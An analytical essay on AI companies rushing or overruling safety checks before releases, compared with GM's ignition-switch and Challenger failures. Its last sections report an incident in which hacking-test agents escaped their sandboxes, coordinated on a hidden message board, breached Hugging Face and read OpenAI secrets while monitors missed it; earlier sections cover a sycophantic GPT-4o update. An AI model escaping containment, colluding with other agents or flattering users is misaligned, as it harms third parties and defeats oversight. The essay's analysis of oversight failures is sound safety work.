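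Leaders may not notice when a team cuts such searches short. Suppose each hour of testing has a 20% chance of finding an obvious flaw and a 1% chance of finding a rare one:

| Hours of testing | Chance of finding the obvious flaw | Chance of finding the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | More than 99.9% | 33% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

A team that halves its testing still finds an obvious flaw almost every time, so its record looks as good as before. But its chance of finding a rare flaw, which may be the one that matters in an advanced model, falls by almost half.

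The size of the effect doesn't carry over from other fields. A team at an AI company won't necessarily respond to a release date as a biologist responds to a rival, and the injury data don't imply that rushed models cause 12.5% more accidents. Uber's test cars are a closer parallel because they used software that was still in development and could harm strangers. But the hazard was easy to foresee, since anyone who tests cars in a city knows that people cross the road in the wrong place. An AI team may not know which ability or behaviour to look for. That could make a long search more valuable, but it could also mean that extra hours are spent on the wrong tests and achieve very little.

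Nobody could run a study like Caskey and Ozel's on major AI accidents, because companies release too few models. Suppose 10% of carefully tested releases led to an incident, and hurrying raised that risk by 12.5%, to 11.25%. A researcher would need about 9,500 careful releases and 9,500 hurried ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hurrying doubled the risk, they would still need about 200 of each.

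Companies could learn more from faults too small to count as accidents. For each release, they could record how much testing the team planned, how much it did, and how many faults later turned up that the missing tests were meant to catch. Faults are much more common than accidents, so a pattern might appear after dozens of releases instead of thousands. Leaders could also use the record to see where testing was neglected, provided they didn't pay teams for low fault counts, which would reward them for not reporting faults.

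## AI products released after testing was cut short or overruled

AI companies don't publish which tests they planned and which they finished, so outsiders usually learn about a hurried release from journalists, former employees or a lawsuit. An official finding, like the NTSB's on the Uber crash, is the strongest evidence because investigators can demand documents and question staff. A company's admission is also good evidence because companies rarely gain by confessing, though they may leave out embarrassing reasons. A named witness puts their reputation at stake. Unnamed sources may know the most, but readers can't tell what they saw or whether they have a grievance.

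### Bing and Bard

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board reviews powerful models before they are first released or used in another product, and that GPT-4 went through this process. It is disputed whether some members of the public were using GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024 that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which hadn't been released. Someone had told him that OpenAI's board hadn't approved the test. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it heard that Bing was acting strangely towards users.

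Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the story appeared, he confirmed what had been a second-hand claim. He told the newspaper that some of the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed those tests beforehand, although it approved them later. Some of the odd answers in India may still have come from earlier models, because Microsoft told the news site Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on such models there since late 2020.

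Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape and that it loved him. Users in India appear to have seen similar behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Business Standard, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft against launching so quickly and that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push* also recounts that others at Microsoft wanted to wait and learn from how people used ChatGPT. Microsoft responded to the bad publicity by limiting the chatbot's responses.

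Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defended the launch by arguing that a company cannot perfect such a product in a laboratory and has to test it with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this approach as testing "in the wild". Mehdi was right that public use reveals faults that a laboratory misses, but Microsoft had already tested its chatbot on people in India, and some of them had reported problems. Microsoft either overlooked these reports or thought the problems tolerable.

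Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, probably under pressure from ChatGPT. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the policy-research group AI Now Institute, worried that companies were releasing such products before anyone fully understood how they would behave. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it a pathological liar, and that one had warned that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. According to the same report, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready.

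Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch that Google labelled an experiment. If her account is right, those leaders received the warning, understood at least some of the risks and released Bard anyway, which would make the release closer to a deliberate risk than an accident.

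### Sworn testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

In May 2026, a court played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company he helped found of abandoning its charitable mission. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had once told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a then-new model to skip the safety board. This was incorrect. When lawyers asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

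Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a charity expert paid by Musk's side, considered such conduct unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it.

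Murati's testimony is stronger, because lying under oath is a crime. But it concerns what Altman told her and doesn't establish that the model avoided a review. She also runs a competing AI company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she accused Altman generally of telling different people opposite things, so she may have been inclined to see a misunderstanding as a lie.

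The trial didn't settle whether Altman had misled a colleague about one model. The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original form, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, so jurors could reject Musk's claim without deciding that question. OpenAI mainly argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

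### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

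OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners". TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi* notes that another company representative, whom the Post didn't name, acknowledged a compressed review. The Post put the review at one week, while Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, put it at nine days. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true, because a team can complete every required test in a week by working very long hours and still have no time to repeat a result that looks wrong.

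The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis after the launch found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment in August rated the model's persuasive ability as "medium", a level its rules allowed it to release. Outsiders can't tell whether more time would have changed the decision. If the Journal was right, though, OpenAI launched the model before learning something the tests were supposed to reveal.

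### From months to days

By April 2025 the complaint had widened from one launch to OpenAI's normal practice. The Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that they previously had months. The report relied on eight unnamed people, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and attributes the hurry to competition from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

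OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Testers who had one week instead of six months would need to work about 26 times as fast to do the same work. Automation might make that possible for a test with fixed questions and answers, but such a speedup is much less plausible for a person looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

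Two of the criticisms were about how OpenAI tested its models rather than how long it spent testing them. OpenAI had said it would give models extra training on dangerous subjects, such as biology, to estimate what a determined user could make them do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and others told the Financial Times that the company had done this only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. People familiar with the tests also said OpenAI sometimes ran them on an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical". That is hard to check from outside, because small amounts of further training can change what a model does.

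Five days after the report, OpenAI released its o3 model. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had evaluated o3 in advance and wrote publicly that it had done so in a relatively short time. METR's statement confirms part of the anonymous account, but METR was describing its own access and couldn't see how long OpenAI's staff had spent on testing.

GPT-4 is also a questionable benchmark for caution, because an early version was answering some Bing users in India before OpenAI announced the model, perhaps during the same six months of testing. A long official test period offers little protection if a business partner can give the public access to the model before testing ends.

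### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case happened two weeks after the Financial Times report. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

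OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. In reinforcement learning, software scores each answer on several measures and adjusts the model to favour answers with high total scores. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

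A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main measure and 6 with users, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. The total depends on how much weight each measure gets:

| Weight on main measure and user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 60% and 40% | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 40% and 60% | 6.8 | 7.0 |

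Training favours the frank answer at the first two settings but flattery at the third, although nobody has asked for flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time might not have revealed the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the employees who spend time talking to each new model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", said the model felt slightly off.

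OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite its testers' impressions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake in the launch was trusting automated tests and A/B data over the testers who had used the model.

The deeper mistake was arguably to treat the A/B test as an independent check. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of those. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in the test because of that flattery.

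Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes the point more precise. Suppose one update in ten is bad. Testers feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of being bad. Users then give it a favourable A/B result. If 80% of good updates and 60% of bad ones get that result, the chance that this one is bad falls only to 20%. If the flaw is flattery and 90% of bad updates get the result, the chance rises to 27%, so the good result should make the company slightly more worried.

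This calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated, and the percentages are invented. The 30% matters most. If testers find something slightly wrong with almost every update, their unease is weak evidence of a serious problem, and OpenAI's decision looks more reasonable than it does in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

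It isn't clear how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour told The New York Times, in a November 2025 story, that the version had seemed too eager to validate users. The newspaper also reported that people given the new version in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a result that a company seeking more regular users would find hard to give up.

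The testers also had no recognised right to halt a release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm. Someone who thought the model's personality was wrong could only advise.

After releasing the update, OpenAI quickly changed the model's instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let some users volunteer for an earlier trial and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. The last promise addresses what went wrong, but it will be hardest to keep when the objection is vague and the commercial data are excellent.

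### Grok 4 and a missing report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, close to a date that Musk had announced beforehand. The day before, its Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI attributed those posts to a software update separate from the underlying language model, and apologised. It didn't delay the launch of the new model.

xAI released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, both employees of xAI's competitors, publicly criticised the company for this. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. Users soon noticed that the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the model's instructions within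 a week and published a safety report in August.

This is weak evidence that anyone shortened a test, because what a company publishes doesn't reliably show how carefully it tested. But xAI did not give outsiders the chance to find gaps in the testing before or soon after the launch. They might have asked about behavior like the odd habit that users discovered within days.

Musk, the head of xAI, admitted at the 2026 trial that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although his company issues them, according to TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. The lawyer's phrase may have confused him, because companies normally call these documents system cards or model cards. If it didn't, he was unfamiliar with the main document in which xAI describes its safety tests.

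### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google's Gemini 3 received very good reviews in November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and he postponed work on advertising, shopping and other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had decided to go ahead.

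Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months. She said the code red had helped by bringing in more resources but wasn't the reason for the release date. The work must have begun before the memo, since nobody could build and test such a model in ten days, but the memo could still have brought the release forward.

The Journal's sources wanted to improve the model, which doesn't mean that it had failed a safety test or that one was unfinished. OpenAI published safety results with the release, and GPT-5.2 caused no scandal like the one in April. The release is a reasonably good example of a company hurrying because of a rival, but a poor example of a company neglecting safety to do so.

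### How good the evidence is

| Release | What happened to the check | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft began before the joint board's review | Company admission, after a denial |
| Bing launch, February 2023 | Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's warning | Unnamed sources |
| Bard, March 2023 | Google went ahead despite reviewers' doubts | Unnamed sources, plus a partial admission by a named manager |
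| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Altman allegedly misled a colleague about the need for a review | Named witness under oath, but no proof that the model skipped the review |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI fitted catastrophic-risk tests into about a week | Company admission by an unnamed representative |
| OpenAI's models, spring 2025 | Testing time fell from months to days | Unnamed sources, with partial support from METR |
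| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User data outweighed testers' doubts | Company admission |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI published no safety report at launch | Public record, but only of the missing report |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | OpenAI refused employees more time for improvements | Unnamed sources |

None of the nine cases is based on an official finding. The evidence is strongest for the Bing test in India and the GPT-4o update, where the companies admitted both the release and what was wrong with the check. It is weaker for the cases people find most suspicious, such as Grok 4.

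The closest example from 2026 is Anthropic's internal release of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. It doesn't quite fit, because the company had added that review rather than shortened a longer one.

### The launches nobody reports

Reporters are most likely to ask about testing after a launch goes badly. Suppose companies make 100 releases and rush the tests for 20 of them:

| | If rushing doubles the risk | If rushing makes no difference |
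|---|---|---|
| Rushed releases that go wrong | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Careful releases that go wrong | 8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Rushed releases that cause no trouble | 16 | 18 |

Journalists investigate the bad launches and write about those where somebody had cut the tests short. They produce four stories in the first case and two in the second. Either way, every rushed release the public hears about has gone wrong. A reader would probably conclude that rushing is very dangerous, even if it had no effect. The nine cases therefore show that companies sometimes shorten or overrule checks, but not how often they do so or how much harm results.

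Studying one product doesn't help much in estimating how often updates turn out to be bad. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of those five was bad, the true rate of bad updates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

The public may also hear about too few cases. GPT-4 Turbo caused no known harm, and the claim that Altman misled Murati about its review might have remained obscure without a lawsuit. Employees leaving OpenAI used to have to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. Kokotajlo, whose shares were worth about $1.7 million, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the clause in 2024 and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that he and other signatories of an open letter about safety had offered few details.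 They blamed confidentiality agreements, which may be true, but their accusation was too general for anyone to check.

OpenAI accounts for five of the nine cases, but that doesn't make it the most careless company, because its problems are more likely to become public. It has the best-known product, many former employees who talk to reporters, and a prominent opponent whose lawsuit put its executives under oath. It also published an unusually frank account of the GPT-4o update. A competitor that made the same mistake and quietly fixed it wouldn't appear in the table.

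### Rivalry inside the company or outside it

Outside competition is the better-supported explanation for most of these releases. Google launched Bard in response to ChatGPT, Google's progress led to the code red, and the Financial Times' sources blamed the pressure to stay ahead. OpenAI also seems to have timed GPT-4o with Google in mind. Leaders passed this pressure on to their teams by setting dates. Nothing in the accounts of these launches suggests that the testers were competing with another team for chips or staff.

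Bing is harder to classify because Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and depended on its models, but the two companies also offered competing chatbots. Microsoft's employees feared losing attention to a partner, much as one department fears losing it to another. Thurrott also describes complaints that Microsoft had slowed investment in its own AI while relying on OpenAI's. Those complaints were about resources inside the company, but no one has linked them to the decision to launch.

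OpenAI's code red shows how outside competition can lead to competition inside a company. Within weeks of a rival releasing a better model, OpenAI had postponed several projects to put more people on ChatGPT. The teams whose work Altman postponed had a reason to show quick results, while those working on GPT-5.2 had been told that the company's position depended on them. Neither group had much to gain by asking for another month. They may have asked anyway, since some employees did want a delay, and the Journal's report doesn't show that those employees feared for their budgets.

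The GPT-4o update comes closest to having a purely internal cause, since OpenAI's explanation mentions no deadline or competitor. Some employees had a vague objection, but figures showed that users were pleased, and the company trusted the figures. This resembles the multitask problem, which can occur without rivalry between the testers and the product team, and even when the same people do both jobs.

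## How warnings fail to cross departments

The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update could tell the people who were about to launch it. But in a large company, an employee who notices something odd may never meet the person with the power to act on it. In *Avogadro Corp*, David Ryan's colleagues don't know what is happening because he hides his work. A warning can also get lost when everybody is honest and each department does its job.

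### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied public inquiries into disasters and found that trouble had often been building for years. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he asked what stops people from getting and using advance warnings. According to *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, he divided a disaster into six stages.

At first, an organisation has beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions that match them. In the second stage, which Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people misunderstand them or don't notice them. A triggering event then exposes the gap in the defences, the harm begins, rescuers respond, and the organisation changes its beliefs.

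Turner gave several reasons why people miss warning signs. An obvious problem may distract them from a bigger one, or they may dismiss complaints from outsiders. Important facts can get lost among irrelevant ones. Staff may break a safety rule because they don't know about it or it is out of date. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. The essay *Disaster Incubation* points out that people can be aware of a problem and still neglect it.

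The reason that best fits a company with many departments is that several groups can be working on one problem with different facts. *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes Turner's description of people who are "unable to obtain precisely the same information about that problem" and so interpret it differently. Turner also thought that organisations coordinate their work partly by persuading decision-makers to ignore the same things. This is usually useful, because engineers could not finish their work if they had to consider everything, but it is dangerous when everyone ignores something that is about to go wrong.

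The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA when she studied the Challenger accident. She called it structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour conceals information. Each office works on its own part of a project, often in its own technical language. Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, so a senior manager may read a conclusion without the doubts about it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather. The NASA managers who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

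Structural secrecy differs from the influence activities that Milgrom and Roberts described, in which a team might keep quiet about a bad result to protect its budget. But the two could reinforce each other. Vaughan named NASA's competitive environment as one cause of its poor flow of information, and a team struggling to keep its chips probably has less time to explain an odd finding to another department.

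A company can have enough evidence of a danger even though no single department does. Suppose, for example, that 1% of test runs involve a serious breach, and the company wants to stop any run where the chance of a breach is at least 20%. Three departments each notice a different odd event, and each event is five times as likely in a run with a breach as in a harmless run.

| Who is judging | Chance of a breach |
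|---|---|
| Someone who has seen none of the events | 1% |
| A department that has seen one | 4.8% |
| Someone who has seen all three | 56% |

Each department correctly applies the company's rule and lets the run continue. (The 56% assumes that the events are otherwise unrelated. Three reports of the same event would count only once.)

The result also depends on people knowing how strongly each event suggests a breach. If they think each event is only 1.5 times as likely with a breach as without one, someone who has seen all three will put the chance of a breach at 3.3% and also let the run continue. Better communication between departments lets people see all three events, but it doesn't correct their underestimate of how strongly those events suggest a breach.

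### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the ignition switch could slip out of "run" while someone was driving, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM admitted that the switch had caused over 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Engineers had known about the stalling for years. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob.

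GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

Much of the delay came from how GM had classified the fault. Staff generally thought a stall in a moving car wasn't a safety problem, because the driver could still steer to the side of the road, according to a passage from the report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. They overlooked the effect on the airbags, and therefore treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience" (GM Authority, 2014). A company can reasonably weigh the cost of fixing an annoyance against the benefit, but it has much stronger reason to spend money and time on a fault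 that might kill people.

Different groups at GM had different pieces of the explanation:

| Group | What it knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers responsible for the switch | It slipped out of position and made cars stall | They didn't realise that the airbags would also stop working |
| Investigators | Cars from 2007 onwards didn't have the problem | They never compared the old switch with the new one |
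| Product safety team | Drivers were complaining | It tried to reproduce the complaints by driving around a company car park |
| Lawyers | GM might have to pay punitive damages | They didn't act on the warnings |

The investigators' failure is the clearest case of a fact that didn't reach the people who needed it. They spent a long time wondering why the later cars didn't stall. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* explains that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a different one for those cars. Insurance Journal (2014) is the source for the car park and the punitive damages. It also reports that top officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew few details about the switch.

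GM did have a way to bring such facts together. Valukas describes a committee called VAPIR, which considered changes to cars already in production. It included engineers responsible for different parts of the vehicle, so that they could recognise when a problem in one part affected another. An engineer who understood the airbags could have asked what happened to them when the car stalled.

The committee seems to be strong evidence that bringing people together isn't enough. Once a problem is labeled "customer convenience", people who meet about it will probably discuss how annoying it is and how much a solution costs. GM's staff also tended to assume that somebody else was responsible, an attitude the report called "cabining of responsibility". This assumption becomes easier to make as more groups look at a problem.

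After the report, GM dismissed 15 employees. Some of them may have deserved it, but Turner thought one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster unless a large organisation unwittingly helps. If he was right, replacing those 15 people wouldn't by itself stop the next engineers from misclassifying a fault.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputed the explanation that GM had failed to understand its own car. It objected that the investigation left out 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator, and noted that GM had lost a court case in the 1970s over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. Three decades later, GM's engineers were still arguing that stalls were not a safety defect. GM may have known better and preferred not to pay for a recall, but this could equally be another example of structural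 secrecy, in which the lawyers knew something that never reached the engineers.

Cost-cutting probably had some influence on the switch itself. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), which analysed 619 pages of GM's engineering documents, blamed the company's habit of pushing suppliers' prices down until quality suffered. That helps explain why GM had a bad switch, but it explains less about why GM took so long to realise the switch was dangerous.

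### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. The test, called ExploitGym, required agents to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, so it ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

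METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a series of occasions when people at the company knew part of what was happening:

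| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work with the models continued |
| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service had failed, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | They opened a security incident and took the service offline |
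| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody had realised that the agents were attacking Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert had led responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and compared findings with Hugging Face |

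OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team that noticed the activity in May or explain whom it told. The company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The breach began 46 days after 26 May and 14 days after the June alert.

The alert may have been hard to interpret at the time, although the decision on 27 June looks terrible in hindsight. It reported suspicious activity on the network, which a test of hacking ability might produce even when nothing is wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one run in 100 involves a real breach, and 95% of breaches set off the alarm. If only 1% of harmless runs also set it off, as might be true of ordinary office tasks, an alarm means a 49% chance of a breach. If 80% do, as might be true of hacking tests, the chance is 1.2%. Staff could therefore come to treat an alarm from this kind of test as routine.

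That is only a partial defence, because the responders had also found the message board. A test of separate agents shouldn't have had a message board, no matter how good the agents were at hacking.

The clearest example of information stopping partway up the company is from early July. The responders learned about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, when OpenAI opened its security incident, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't know the board existed or understand why agents' messages to each other mattered. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* also reports that OpenAI hadn't yet understood the full scale of what it was seeing.

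Without that knowledge, restarting the evaluations on 7 July was a fairly natural decision. OpenAI had apparently found a weakness in a piece of software, and it had blocked the weakness and told the developer. This would have been a good response to an ordinary flaw, but the agents had been searching for ways out of their sandboxes and sharing what they learned, so they were likely to look for another weakness. They were back on the internet by 8 July.

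The exchange on 17 July shows how a reasonable assumption can mislead an investigation. OpenAI thought it might be a victim of the Hugging Face break-in, so it asked about its own data. Three days later, the companies discovered they had been investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. If it already had that name on 17 July, a fuller conversation might have revealed the connection at once.

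That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented a second breach. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### The monitors that were watching something else

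OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had mainly used them on agents that helped employees write code, rather than on research work such as these evaluations. The conventional security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but it detected unusual network activity and couldn't show what the agents were trying to do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

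OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though the company made the estimate after learning what kind of behaviour to look for. An earlier alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, since staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

The missing monitors are an organisational problem as well as a technical one, because one part of OpenAI had a tool that would have been valuable to another part. The people running ExploitGym may have thought the sandboxes made monitoring unnecessary, since the agents weren't supposed to be able to reach anything important. Another possible explanation is that monitoring uses computing power that other teams want, but OpenAI hasn't said that it left these evaluations unmonitored for that reason.

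### Would sharing the information have been enough?

On 27 June, responders connected the alert, the test and the message board, but staff misunderstood what these facts meant and saw no reason to stop the run. In early July, the leaders didn't have all those facts. Telling them about the board might have changed the decision to restart the evaluations, but only if somebody had also explained that the agents were cooperating to get around the restrictions.

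OpenAI's explanation supports this view. The company reported that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist. Security engineers look for intruders or holes in the software, while researchers who study misbehaving models look for signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. In this case each would have needed the other's knowledge, much as GM's switch engineers needed somebody who understood airbags. OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can stop a run.

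Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who thought accidents in complex systems were inevitable, added that investigations examine systems that failed and leave out similar ones that didn't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts from hacking tests had previously turned out to be harmless. The advice on 27 June was a mistake, but a much more understandable one if there had been hundreds of harmless alerts than if there had been only a few.

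Requiring everyone to share everything wouldn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag. Sending every flag to every department would bury the important ones, another difficulty Turner described. The company needs somebody who can recognise when two facts are related.

AI companies also have less time than GM did. The signs that GM missed accumulated over more than a decade, which gave its staff many chances to connect them. At OpenAI the signs accumulated over weeks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the activity at Hugging Face happened within 13 hours. Departments that met weekly could easily have missed the whole attack.

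### Warnings that did reach executives

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carried the story, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

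If people with the power to act receive a warning, recognise it and still respond poorly, better communication between departments wouldn't fix the failure. Structural secrecy doesn't explain it, because the warning reached them. Turner's incubation period doesn't either, because it covers only signs that people miss or misunderstand.

The reporters saw messages, which are better evidence than an unnamed person's memory of a conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security. The emails contained a general warning about monitoring, not a report that agents were already escaping, so executives could have read them without expecting anything like the Hugging Face attack. But better monitoring might well have detected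 the attack.

If the newspaper's account is right, the pressure came from a release date, which fits the evidence on deadlines better than the idea that teams neglect safety to compete for chips. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's shows that pressure on a team's budget caused the incident. OpenAI doesn't explain why the evaluations restarted as early as 7 July, so outsiders can't tell whether somebody was trying to meet a schedule, keep a share of compute, or neither.

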